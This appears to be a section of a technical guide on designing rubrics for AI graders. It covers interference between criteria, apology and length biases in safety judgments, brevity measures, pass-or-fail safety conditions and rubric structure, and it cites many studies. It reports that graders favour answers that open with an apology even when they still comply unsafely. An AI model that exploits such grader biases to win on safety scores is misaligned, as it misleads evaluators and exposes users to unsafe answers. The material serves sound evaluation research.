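Many prompts ask for separate scores and then an overall verdict. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the verdict follows from the scores. Four models compared pairs of answers to requests from Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Each model then considered how much each criterion should matter and gave an overall verdict, all in one call.

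Feuer and colleagues predicted the overall verdict from the five criterion scores, first with a weighted sum and then with a formula that also allowed for curved relationships and interactions between criteria. The table shows the share of the variation in verdicts that the better of the two formulas left unexplained.

| Grader | Unexplained variation in its overall verdicts |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
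| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

Some of this variation may be legitimate. The prompt told graders to weigh the criteria according to the subject, so safety could count heavily in a medical answer and hardly at all in a poem. A formula with the same weights for every request counts such differences in weighting as unexplained variation. The program also counted replies it could not read as ties, which adds noise. Neither point seems enough to explain a figure near 90%. All four graders are now old, so newer ones may do better.

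The criterion scores were also closely correlated, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most of the ten pairs of criteria. At least three of these highly correlated pairs must involve safety or conciseness, and it's hard to see why a safer or shorter answer would so reliably be better in other ways. Scoring the criteria one at a time changed the scores considerably but not the ranking of the models, so a developer who only needs a ranking may gain little from it.

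The prompt should ask the grader for criterion scores but not an overall verdict. A program can then add up the scores with fixed weights. This doesn't correct a halo effect in the scores, but it prevents the grader from giving an overall verdict that ignores them.

### How verdicts change when criteria share a prompt

The most direct test of whether a model scores each criterion independently keeps the answer and one criterion fixed and changes the other criteria in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) did this with three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model judged the criteria for an answer in separate calls and then all together, with at most ten criteria per answer.

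On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B gave the same full set of verdicts in both modes for only 36% of answers, although 88.7% of its individual verdicts matched. If each of ten verdicts had an independent 88.7% chance of matching, all ten would match only 30% of the time. The changes are therefore spread over many answers, with few in each. Random error alone does not explain them, since each model agreed with itself at least 98% of the time when it repeated the same task with a different random seed.

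The smaller models were less consistent. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same verdict in both modes on 73.3% of individual criteria, and its full set of verdicts matched for 8% of answers. Even the largest model was less consistent with graded scales than with pass-or-fail verdicts. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B gave the same score in both modes 72.0% of the time.

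Three further tests helped to locate the cause:

- More criteria caused larger changes. On ResearchQA, the average difference between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.
- Changing only the order of the criteria altered 10.0% of Qwen3-32B's verdicts on HealthBench, nearly as many as the 11.3% that changed between separate and joint calls. Much of the interference may therefore have little to do with what the other criteria say.
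- Adding irrelevant criteria from other conversations altered 10.8% of the same model's verdicts.

A total can hide these changes. For example, Qwen3-14B graded an unsourced answer to a question about business ethics. In separate calls, it gave the answer 3 out of 5 for comprehension, 3 for factual support and 4 for readability. In a joint call, it gave 4, 2 and 4. The total was 10 both times, but a developer monitoring factual support would have seen a lower score from the joint call.

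The model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each part of the earlier text, suggest that its analysis of one criterion influences its analysis of the next. In ten sample gradings, Qwen3-14B gave 16.8% of its attention to its analysis of the first criterion while analyzing the second. Training the model to reason about each criterion in a joint call as it would in a separate call reduced this to 4.8%. The same training raised Qwen3-32B's agreement between joint and separate grading on ResearchQA from 72.0% to 88.0%, but it didn't help on HealthBench. Only developers who can train their grader can use this method.

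None of this proves that separate verdicts are better. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often in separate calls (83.0%) than in joint calls (81.5%), but the two 8-billion-parameter models agreed with GPT-4.1 more often in joint calls. Seeing related criteria together might help a weak grader notice details it would otherwise miss.

### Accuracy and cost of the two modes

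Human labels are a firmer test of accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three inexpensive current models as rubric graders on material that people had already graded. The material came from seven benchmarks and included essays, conversations, chemistry answers and medical advice, with 5,003 combinations of text and criterion in total. Each model graded every combination twice, once with one criterion per call and once with the whole rubric in a single call.

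| Grader | Verdicts that changed between modes | Verdicts that changed when the joint call ran twice | Accuracy of joint minus separate calls, in points | Cost of separate calls relative to joint calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | +1.5 | 1.82 times |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | +1.4 | 1.79 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | +0.3 | 1.56 times |

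Running the identical joint request twice changed 54% to 64% as many verdicts as switching modes did, so more than half of the changes between modes could be random variation. The second column comes from a sample of about a tenth of the texts, but for all three graders, switching modes changed more verdicts than repeating the request did, by a statistically significant margin.

Joint calls were slightly more accurate overall than separate ones, but the difference came entirely from one set of essays by learners of English. The graders were far too strict with those essays, and Luna and Gemini became a little less strict when they were given the whole rubric. Their accuracy on the essays rose by about 6 points, though Luna still matched the human score only a fifth of the time. Without the essays, no grader's accuracy differed significantly between joint and separate calls. The joint runs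 took place eight days after the separate ones, so an unannounced update to a model could also have affected the comparison.

Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost less than twice as much at list prices. Much of the cost is the text the grader writes while reasoning, and it reasons about all the criteria whether they are scored separately or together. Providers also charge less for opening text that many prompts share, which benefits separate calls more. These rubrics had only about five criteria per text. With HealthBench's full lists, both the extra cost and the interference would probably be greater.

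Scoring each quality in a separate call can work less well than scoring them all in one joint call when graders must explain their verdicts. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested twelve graders in several languages and found that separate calls lowered the average macro-F1 by 3.0 points compared with joint calls when graders had to give explanations, but by only 0.2 points when they did not. Adding explanations to separate calls hurt verdicts on truthfulness (4.6 points) and safety (1.7 points) most. A developer who uses separate calls should check whether asking for explanations makes the verdicts worse.

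### Choosing between one call and several

Scoring each criterion in a separate call makes the scores more independent, but experiments so far haven't shown that it makes them more accurate. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference with one criterion per call. The choice therefore depends on how the developer will use the scores.

If you need only a total or a ranking of models, one joint call is usually enough, as long as a program calculates the total. Some of the interference will cancel out, as it did in the business ethics example, and the money saved could pay for a second grader or more questions.

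If one criterion's score is used on its own to make a decision, that criterion should be graded in a separate call. For example, a safety score used to decide whether a user sees an answer should not depend on whether the rubric also mentions style. The remaining criteria can share a second call, so grading takes two calls per answer however long the rubric is.

Separate calls are also easier to maintain. When a developer adds a criterion to a joint prompt, verdicts on the existing criteria may change, and new scores are no longer comparable with old ones. With separate calls, the old prompts and their scores stay as they were.

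A developer can measure how much the criteria in their rubric interfere with each other by grading a sample of answers twice, once with all the criteria in one call and once with a separate call for each. Repeating one of the runs shows how many verdicts change by chance. Human labels for the same sample show which method is more accurate and can reveal errors that both share. Shared errors can remain because a separate call removes the other criteria from the prompt but doesn't change the answer's tone or length, so an apology or extra text can still affect a safety grade.

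## Keeping tone out of safety and brevity scores

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) measured how much an apology shifts a grader's verdict when the grader is judging only safety. Length also biases verdicts, but a developer who tries to correct this by simply rewarding short answers will also reward answers that leave out a warning.

### An apology in front of an unsafe answer

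Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant used 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm and other sensitive subjects. Eleven graders from five model families read each prompt with two answers and decided which answer was safer, or called a tie. The experimenters altered answers in four ways:

- an apology at the start ("I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this")
- an invented source
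- a closing offer of further help
- a longer rewording with no new information, written by Cohere's model Command R

None of these changes made an answer safer. An answer that promoted a conspiracy theory still promoted it after the apology.

In the first test, the grader compared each answer with an altered copy of itself, so the right verdict was always a tie. The result is the share of pairs the altered copy won minus the share the original won. The second test, which is closer to real use, compared answers from two different models. The experimenters altered all of one model's answers and measured how much its win rate changed. They also measured the effect of swapping the order of the answers.

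| Grader | Copy with apology | Copy with fake source | Longer copy | Copy with closing offer | Rival answers: apology | Rival answers: order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | −10 | −25 | −14 | 15 | −4 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | −4 | −14 | 0 | 13 | −15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | −7 | −9 | 2 | 12 | −23 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | −16 | −12 | 10 | 10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | −19 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 18 |
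| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 12 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | −4 | −5 | −17 | 4 | −16 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | −9 | −22 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | −3 | −5 | 0 | 1 | −12 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Command R | −49 | −48 | 8 | −4 | −8 | 0 |

All figures are percentage points. In the last column, a negative number means that the grader favoured the second answer.

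Nine of the eleven graders strongly preferred the copy with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo chose it almost every time. The effect was smaller with rival answers, which usually differed in safety, but a model could still gain up to 15 points by apologising before it complied. Fake sources lowered win rates by up to 8 points. Longer wording and closing offers changed win rates by at most 2 points.

The prompt may partly explain why length had only a small effect. It included a sample comparison between an answer and a longer rewording of it, with "Tie" as the correct verdict, but no such example for apologies. Besides setting a tone, the apology falsely announced a refusal, so "I'm sorry" alone might have had less effect.

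Random error can't explain the shifts. When the graders repeated the same task, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, but no grader's win rates moved by more than 0.6 points. Measuring agreement with human annotators would not have exposed the bias, because Command R Plus, which the apology barely affected, agreed with them less often than GPT-4o did (62% versus 68%).

In ordinary conversation, too, an apology is a poor guide to whether a model has changed its claim. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how models reply when a user disputes a claim. Replies that apologised kept the original claim 58.7% of the time, compared with 68.1% for replies without an apology.

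Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried three panels that decided by majority vote. The best one consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen partly because some of their biases ran in opposite directions. This panel was much steadier than most single graders, but the apology and the order of the answers still affected its decisions. Llama favoured the first answer by 18 points and Claude the second by 16, so these biases could largely cancel. But both models favoured the apology, and their two votes were enough to decide the outcome. The researchers also chose the panel's members using results from the same experiment, which probably makes the panel look better than it is.

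### Warning the grader about length and tone

Nobody seems to have repeated the apology test with graders released in 2026. The closest study is *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026). Six graders, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it was safe, was helpful or contained warnings. The replies covered subjects such as finance, and each also had ten edited versions that differed in formality, length or structure.

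The safety verdicts on these versions nearly always matched, but agreement corrected for chance was much lower. The graders gave most replies the same verdict, so many matches would occur by chance and are weak evidence that the graders ignored style. Some edits also made a recommendation stronger or weaker, which could justify a different safety verdict.

Formatting, which Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did not test, affects some recent graders more than length does. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five graders the same content in plain prose and with markdown, the codes that produce headings, bullets and bold type. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the markdown version more often than the plain one by 76 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4 by 68 and GPT-4o by 10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the graders chose it 73% to 97%.

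The easiest remedy is to name the bias in the prompt. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* with about 500 pairs of answers for each bias. They also tried a self-critique, in which the grader checks its first verdict for the named bias and then decides again. The table shows how often each grader chose the correct answer.

| Bias | Grader | Ordinary prompt | Bias named in the prompt | Self-critique |
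| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Length | GPT-oss-120B | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Length | Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Positive tone | Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4% | 90.8% | 89.8% |
| Positive tone | GPT-oss-120B | 86.2% | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| Positive tone | Gemma 4 26B | 78.9% | 81.2% | 82.5% |
| Fake citations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
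| Fake citations | GPT-oss-120B | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Fake citations | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

A warning about length made almost no difference, and a warning about tone helped two of the three graders a little. The large gains came from warnings about fake citations, but they are hard to interpret because the citations always appeared in the wrong answer. A grader that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100% but would be useless for grading research summaries.

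Self-critique improved all nine results but takes extra calls. Part of the gain may come from letting the grader consider the question twice. When Claude checked for "any systematic bias", its accuracy on the length test was 94.8%, barely higher than with the ordinary prompt, so naming the bias mattered there. On the tone test, the general check worked as well as the specific one. Every question in these tests had a correct answer, so the results may not apply to judgements of safety or style.

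### Correcting for length after grading

A grader told to ignore length must still work out which parts of a long answer are useful. One alternative is to let the grader favour long answers and then remove the effect from the results. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 requests in which a version of GPT-4 compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Before this correction, the benchmark was easy to game. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

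The correction fits a regression to the grader's verdicts:

P(m beats b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x)

Here m is the model under test, b is the baseline and σ again turns the sum into a probability. The θ terms are the quality of the two models. ΔL is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the estimated effect of length on the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so the hundredth extra sentence matters less than the first. The last term accounts for the difficulty of request x. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long.

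After the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed prompts. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and the human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although this increase was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

The correction created a new loophole. A developer could cut short the answers on which a model did badly, and the regression would then attribute the losses to length and restore the points. Dubois and his coauthors closed the loophole by limiting how large φ could become. The method still can't produce a fair grade for one answer, because it adjusts a model's win rate over hundreds of requests. It also always treats length as irrelevant, so a model whose answers are longer because they contain necessary warnings may lose credit for them.

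Developers can also make answers about the same length before grading them. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), models rewrote their summaries until each was within 10% of a target length. The longer summary's share of wins fell from about 74% to 57%. A fixed length suits summaries, which often have a word limit, but makes little sense for questions that need answers of very different lengths.

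### Brevity as a criterion

The other treatment is to score brevity openly, which requires a standard for how long an answer should be. A rule that shorter is better would replace a preference for long answers with one for short answers, and a grader that applied it consistently would give an empty answer the highest score.

Soumik's experiment shows how to tell a dislike of padding from a dislike of length. One set of pairs compared an answer with a version about 2.8 times as long that was mostly filler. Another compared a full answer with a copy cut to about 40% of its length. Llama 3.3 70B and both Gemini graders tended to prefer the padded versions, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the originals. But Claude chose the full answer over the shortened one 96% of the time, which a grader that simply preferred short answers would not have done.

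A rubric that doesn't score brevity may not help. Soumik's rubric asked for scores on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. It changed graders' agreement with human votes on MT-Bench by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, and no grader improved significantly. None of the methods he tried reduced length bias in every model.

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) offer a usable standard in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* For each of 304 simple requests, they wrote a "minimal sufficient answer", the shortest one that is still correct, clear and complete enough for a typical user. The penalty for an answer is:

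excess = max(0, L − B)

An answer's excess length is max(0, L − B), where L is its length in characters and B is the length of the minimal answer. If the minimal answer is "Canberra", which has 8 characters, a 60-character answer has an excess of 52. An answer shorter than the minimum has an excess of zero, so a model gains nothing by cutting essential content. The measure doesn't cover correctness or safety, which need their own scores.

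Few open-ended questions have one agreed minimal answer. *ConCISE* (Ghafari, Kol and colleagues, 2025) measures wordiness without one, partly by having a model delete as many words as it can without changing the meaning. The more it can delete, the wordier the answer is rated. But the model might also delete a warning as unnecessary, and a careful answer would then be rated as wordy.

A developer can combine the two ideas by first listing what the answer must contain, including its warnings. A sentence is then needless if the user could act correctly and safely without it. If tone has its own score, the brevity criterion should allow for it, perhaps by exempting one sentence of sympathy. Otherwise the same sentence gains points for tone and loses them for brevity.

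### Safety criteria without the word "safe"

A safety criterion has a different problem, because graders already apply a built-in standard of safety. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) had thirteen graders classify user requests as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The graders were about as accurate without the policy. The researchers then changed the policy, for example by making any mention of sexual content unsafe. On a set of requests in four languages, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the graders changed only about 5%.

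The graders followed the changed policies more than twice as well when they sorted the same requests into "class 1" and "class 2", with no mention of safety. They had evidently understood the new definitions but did not fully apply them when the prompt asked about safety. A criterion that names a fact to look for, such as "tells the user not to mix the two", should therefore work better than "is safe". Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant similarly recommend asking whether an answer contains a specific kind of harmful content instead of which answer is safer. Neither team tested whether an apology in the answer would still bias graders who were asked such questions.

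### One overall grade, an average and a pass-or-fail condition

In an invented example, a user asks during a power cut how to run a portable generator in the garage. The blunt answer reads: "Don't. It gives off carbon monoxide, which can kill you even with the garage door open. Run it outside, well away from doors and windows."

The warm answer is about 150 words long. It expresses sympathy about the power cut, explains how to start the generator and what to plug in first, and ends with good wishes. It suggests leaving the garage door open for fresh air but never mentions carbon monoxide.

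The grader scores safety and tone from 0 to 10. Brevity starts at 10 and loses a point for each needless sentence. The warm answer has four needless sentences, so it scores 6 for brevity.

| Method | Blunt answer | Warm answer | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One overall grade | 6 | 8 | The warm answer wins |
| Separate scores for safety, brevity and tone | 10, 10, 3 | 2, 6, 10 | No decision yet |
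| Equal average of the three scores | 7.7 | 6.0 | The blunt answer wins, but both reach a pass mark of 6 |
| Pass or fail on safety, then the average of brevity and tone | Pass, 6.5 | Fail | Only the blunt answer is acceptable |

In the overall grade, the friendly tone masks the missing warning. Separate scores for tone and safety make the problem visible, but averaging them obscures much of it again, because each extra point for tone offsets a point lost for safety. If the developer shows users any answer that scores at least 6, they will see the friendly answer without the warning.

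Changing the weights doesn't reliably solve this. With weights w_s, w_b and w_t for safety, brevity and tone, the blunt answer leads by 8w_s + 4w_b − 7w_t. A companion app that gave tone 60% of the weight, safety 30% and brevity 10% would rank the warm answer first by 1.4 points. Giving safety more weight would correct this case, but a pass-or-fail condition works with any weights for the other scores.

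The condition works only if the grader judges safety correctly. If the warm tone leads the grader to wrongly pass the second answer on safety, that answer wins by 8.0 to 6.5. The safety criterion should therefore be concrete, such as "tells the user not to run the generator in the garage and gives carbon monoxide as the reason".

A pass-or-fail condition also makes grading mistakes more serious, because one wrong verdict rejects an answer outright instead of just lowering its average score. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) found in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* that rewording a safety policy without changing its meaning could reverse up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the usual noise. It makes sense to keep the condition for the few most important criteria, grade those more than once, and send split verdicts to a person. In training, giving every failed answer a zero also leaves the model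 with no information about which one came closest to passing. The developer can instead rank failed answers by their safety scores, as long as they all stay below every answer that passed.

Answers like the warm one are common. *Before You Continue* (2026) tested thirteen models on messages from users who were about to do something unsafe but had asked about something else. Only 30.5% of 11,401 replies caught the problem. Most of the others answered the question competently without addressing the danger. Claude Opus 5 caught the most, at 84.9%, but also raised the most false alarms, at 7.0%. A safety rubric that rewards warnings therefore also needs a criterion that penalizes unnecessary ones.

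Averages have also hidden changes in safety. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) compared three OpenAI models in emotionally difficult conversations. From GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini, the score for detecting a crisis rose from 8.41 to 9.20, while the score for safe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. The weighted total rose only from 9.07 to 9.20, with no significant difference between the models. All the scores came from one automated grading platform, so their accuracy is uncertain, but they still show how a weighted total can hide opposite changes in its parts.

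No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of scoring safety, brevity and tone separately. Researchers could test this by writing each answer in eight versions, covering every combination of with or without the warning, padded or not, and warm or blunt. Graders would then score all eight with one overall grade, with three scores in one call, and with three separate calls. The key result would be how much the safety score changes when only the tone or the padding changes.

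### When tone is part of safety

A cold reply can itself harm a person in distress, for instance by discouraging them from seeking help, so excluding tone from the safety score would leave out something that matters. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) include tone in *DistressBench*, a set of 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians revised or wrote a rubric for each conversation, with criteria for compassion as well as for recognising the crisis, calming the situation and pointing to help.

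Models that showed compassion did not always meet the other criteria. The median model among the 25 tested met 85.2% of the weighted criteria for compassion but only 46.0% of those for de-escalation. When models met every criterion for recognising the crisis, they still missed at least one recommended source of help or safety step 35.3% of the time.

The benchmark's score is a weighted average with no pass-or-fail condition, so a reply can make up for a missing crisis line by being compassionate. The median model earned 71.4% of the available weight but met every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations. Requiring every criterion would be too strict, because models still offered some route to human help in 94.5% of a sample of 200 conversations where they had recognised the crisis but missed a step. It would be more sensible to require that the reply offer a route to help that suits the danger.

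Scoring brevity needs similar caution. Longer replies to the same conversation tended to score higher (correlation 0.43), and correcting for length moved the top model from first place to seventh. But naming a crisis line or making a safety plan takes words, so part of that correction probably penalised good care.

Warmth is also easy to fake. The rubric in *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) limits the empathy score to 3 out of 5 when a reply offers only hollow reassurance. When three models graded 3,000 messages with it, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.24 on empathy and 0.80 on the yes-or-no question of whether the conversation showed a crisis. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one reply in a self-harm emergency as exemplary. It marked 9.7% of crisis replies as failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 30.8%. The graders clearly disagreed, but which of them was right is less certain,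 because the only human reference was one psychologist, who had helped design the rubric.

A rubric for such conversations can divide tone into behaviors a grader can check, such as acknowledging what the person said and not blaming them. These behaviors belong with the safety criteria, while general friendliness stays in the tone score. Offering suitable help should remain a separate requirement, and warmth should not count toward it.

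## How the wording, order and detail of a rubric change the grades

A developer may want a rubric to bring a grader's scores closer to experts' scores, make them repeatable, or remove a particular bias. One change to a rubric can affect these aims differently. For example, listing the highest score first altered nearly half of one small grader's scores but slightly improved its agreement with people.

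### Five ways to use an expert rubric

RAND, an American research organisation, tested whether more elaborate rubrics bring grades closer to those of experts. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), Dev, Paskov and colleagues compared five methods:

- Single rubric: one call with the experts' own rubric.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules and examples.
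- List of items: a separate yes-or-no call for each item the answer should contain. The score is the number of items met.
- Criteria decomposition: a model breaks the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm chooses their weights.
- Prompt optimisation: a program called DSPy searches for the prompt with the smallest grading error.

Decomposition and optimisation require graded examples. Expert grades are scarce, so the researchers used synthetic examples. GPT-4.1 wrote answers meant to deserve a particular score, and the researchers kept each answer only if a second model, o4-mini, gave it that score.

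All four benchmarks came with human grades:

- PERSUADE: 235 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, scored from 1 to 6
- HarmBench: 596 replies to harmful requests, scored from 0 to 3 by adding up three people's yes-or-no verdicts on whether the model had complied
- BioTAQ: 48 answers to specialist biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 items
- TwistDNA: 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software, scored from 0 to 6

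The graders were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The table averages their errors. Each error is the absolute difference between the model's grade and the expert grade, as a percentage of the scale. An error of 12.9% on the essays is about 0.6 points.

| Method | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single rubric | 12.9% | 11.9% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
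| Metaprompting | 13.5% | 45.4% | 18.2% | 11.7% |
| List of items | not tested | not tested | 14.6% | 9.2% |
| Criteria decomposition | 15.6% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Prompt optimisation | 25.8% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 19.0% |

The single rubric had the lowest average error on three of the four benchmarks. RAND's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the five graders with two weaker ones, Prometheus (an older model trained for grading) and GPT-4.1 nano. The weaker graders also used the single rubric, so the reduction shows the benefit of a better model rather than of the single rubric.

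Some of the large errors may come from prompts that failed. On HarmBench, four of the five models had an error of 43.6% or 43.7% with metaprompting. On TwistDNA, four had an error of exactly 18.8% with prompt optimisation. Different models would not normally be wrong by the same amount, so these prompts may have led the models to give nearly every answer the same score. If so, these errors are a good reason to test a rewritten prompt before using it, but weak evidence that longer rubrics are worse. On the essays, where this did not happen, metaprompting did almost as well as the single rubric.

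### Why the simple version did well

The single rubric was simple in that it used one call, but its essay version describes all six scores in detail, covering argument, evidence, organisation, vocabulary and grammar. None of the five methods grades without a rubric, so the study can't show how much a rubric helps.

The experts had also graded with the original rubric, which probably gave it an advantage, because a rewrite can only move the grader away from the standard they applied. For instance, the rewritten essay rubric added a rule that any essay under 50 words scores 1, and another that caps the score at 3 if an essay fails badly on one quality.

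Dev and colleagues suggest that decomposition and optimisation fitted the synthetic examples too closely. Their results are consistent with this, as GPT-4.1 mini with the decomposed essay rubric had an error of 9.0% on synthetic essays and 14.2% on real ones. The difference may also arise because essays written to match a score are easier to grade.

Three administrative assistants with no special training in writing also graded 141 of the essays, with an average error of 15.9%. GPT-4.1's error on the same essays was 3 points lower. Grading 47 essays cost about $300 in wages, compared with $0.19 for GPT-4.1.

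### Where item lists may help

On BioTAQ, the list of items reduced grading error for the three smaller models and increased it for the two larger ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, GPT-4o mini's from 17.5% to 14.8% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 15.2% to 13.6%. GPT-4.1's rose from 12.0% to 14.4% and GPT-4o's from 13.1% to 14.6%. The test used only 48 questions, so only Claude's improvement is large compared with the margin of error. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to apply many criteria in one prompt, which fits the evidence that rubric interference is worse in small graders.

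The method's error also fell as the lists got longer. This may be partly because a wrongly passed item and a wrongly failed one cancel out in the total, which has more chances to happen in a long list. The evidence for the longest lists is thin, with only one question at each length from 17 to 22 items.

On TwistDNA, all five models did better with the single rubric. A list is still worth trying when the grader is small and the items are separate facts, but the developer should compare it with the single rubric on some expert-graded answers.

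### Fixing the rubric and demanding evidence

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, using a method called Rulers that adds structure in three stages.

First, a model converts the rubric into a checklist, and the program locks it so that every text faces the same one. Second, the grader marks each item as absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2) and cites evidence from the text. The program checks that evidence against the text where it can. For a quality with n items, the marks d₁ to dₙ give:

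μ = (d₁ + … + dₙ) / 2n

Marks of 2, 1 and 0 give μ = 3/6 = 0.5, which becomes a 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The third stage uses 200 human-scored texts to translate these scores into the grade people would give. A regression combines the scores for the different qualities into one number, z. The program then matches rankings:

grade = F_human⁻¹(F_model(z)), rounded to a valid score

Here F_model(z) is the share of the 200 texts with a combined score of z or lower, and F_human⁻¹ gives the human score at the same percentile. A text at the 70th percentile of the grader's scores gets the score at the 70th percentile of the human scores.

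Hong and colleagues measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance and penalises a two-point difference four times as heavily as a one-point difference:

QWK = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (U − L)²

O is the number of times the grader gave score i and people gave score j, E is the number expected by chance, and U and L are the ends of the scale. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini. The middle column shows direct scoring with the raw rubric after the same correction, based on 200 human-scored texts.

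| Texts | Direct scoring | Direct scoring, corrected | Rulers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Rulers had the highest agreement in 14 of 16 combinations of grader and dataset. The exceptions were two Llama models on the summaries, where CheckEval, a simpler checklist method, did better.

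The correction alone accounts for between a third and just over half of the gain over direct scoring. The source of the rest is less clear. On the argumentative essays, Rulers still reached 0.68 with either the locked checklist or the evidence removed, so neither seems to contribute much by itself. Both versions kept the regression, which can learn from human scores how much each quality should count, whereas corrected direct scoring gave the regression only a single number.

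Requiring the grader to cite evidence also lets a person check a cited passage, which is quicker than checking a whole essay. But a quotation may appear in the essay without supporting the verdict.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

The tasks and models can't be the main reason the conclusions differ, because both studies included argumentative student essays and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

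The choice of measure explains part of it. Suppose people give half the essays a 3 and the other half a 4. A grader that gives every essay a 3 is wrong by half a point on average, or 10% of a scale from 1 to 6. This error is smaller than any method achieved on RAND's essays, but the grader's QWK would be zero because its grades don't distinguish between the essays. Rulers addresses this weakness by matching the distribution of its grades to that of human grades.

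The human-scored examples probably matter most. Hong and colleagues also tested three structured methods without them: CheckEval, another that scores each quality separately, and a third that first extracts the relevant parts of the text. Across all graders and datasets, these methods beat direct scoring in 24 of 48 comparisons, the rate expected by chance. This fits RAND's finding that structure alone does not reliably improve agreement with experts.

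A developer with no human scores should therefore start with the experts' rubric in a single call. If a few hundred scored examples are available, a checklist and a regression are worth testing. On the argumentative essays, 100 examples worked almost as well as 200 (0.70 and 0.71). On the summaries, 100 examples were not enough. Rulers scored 0.34 with them, while corrected direct scoring reached 0.37.

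### Graded examples and the choice of grader

A simpler way to use human grades is to put a few of them in the prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with Autorubric on students' answers to four college chemistry questions. Gemini 3 Flash judged 27 yes-or-no criteria. Five graded examples raised its accuracy on 819 verdicts from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 verdicts but introducing 32 new errors. In earlier work, a much smaller model trained on the task reached 86.8%.

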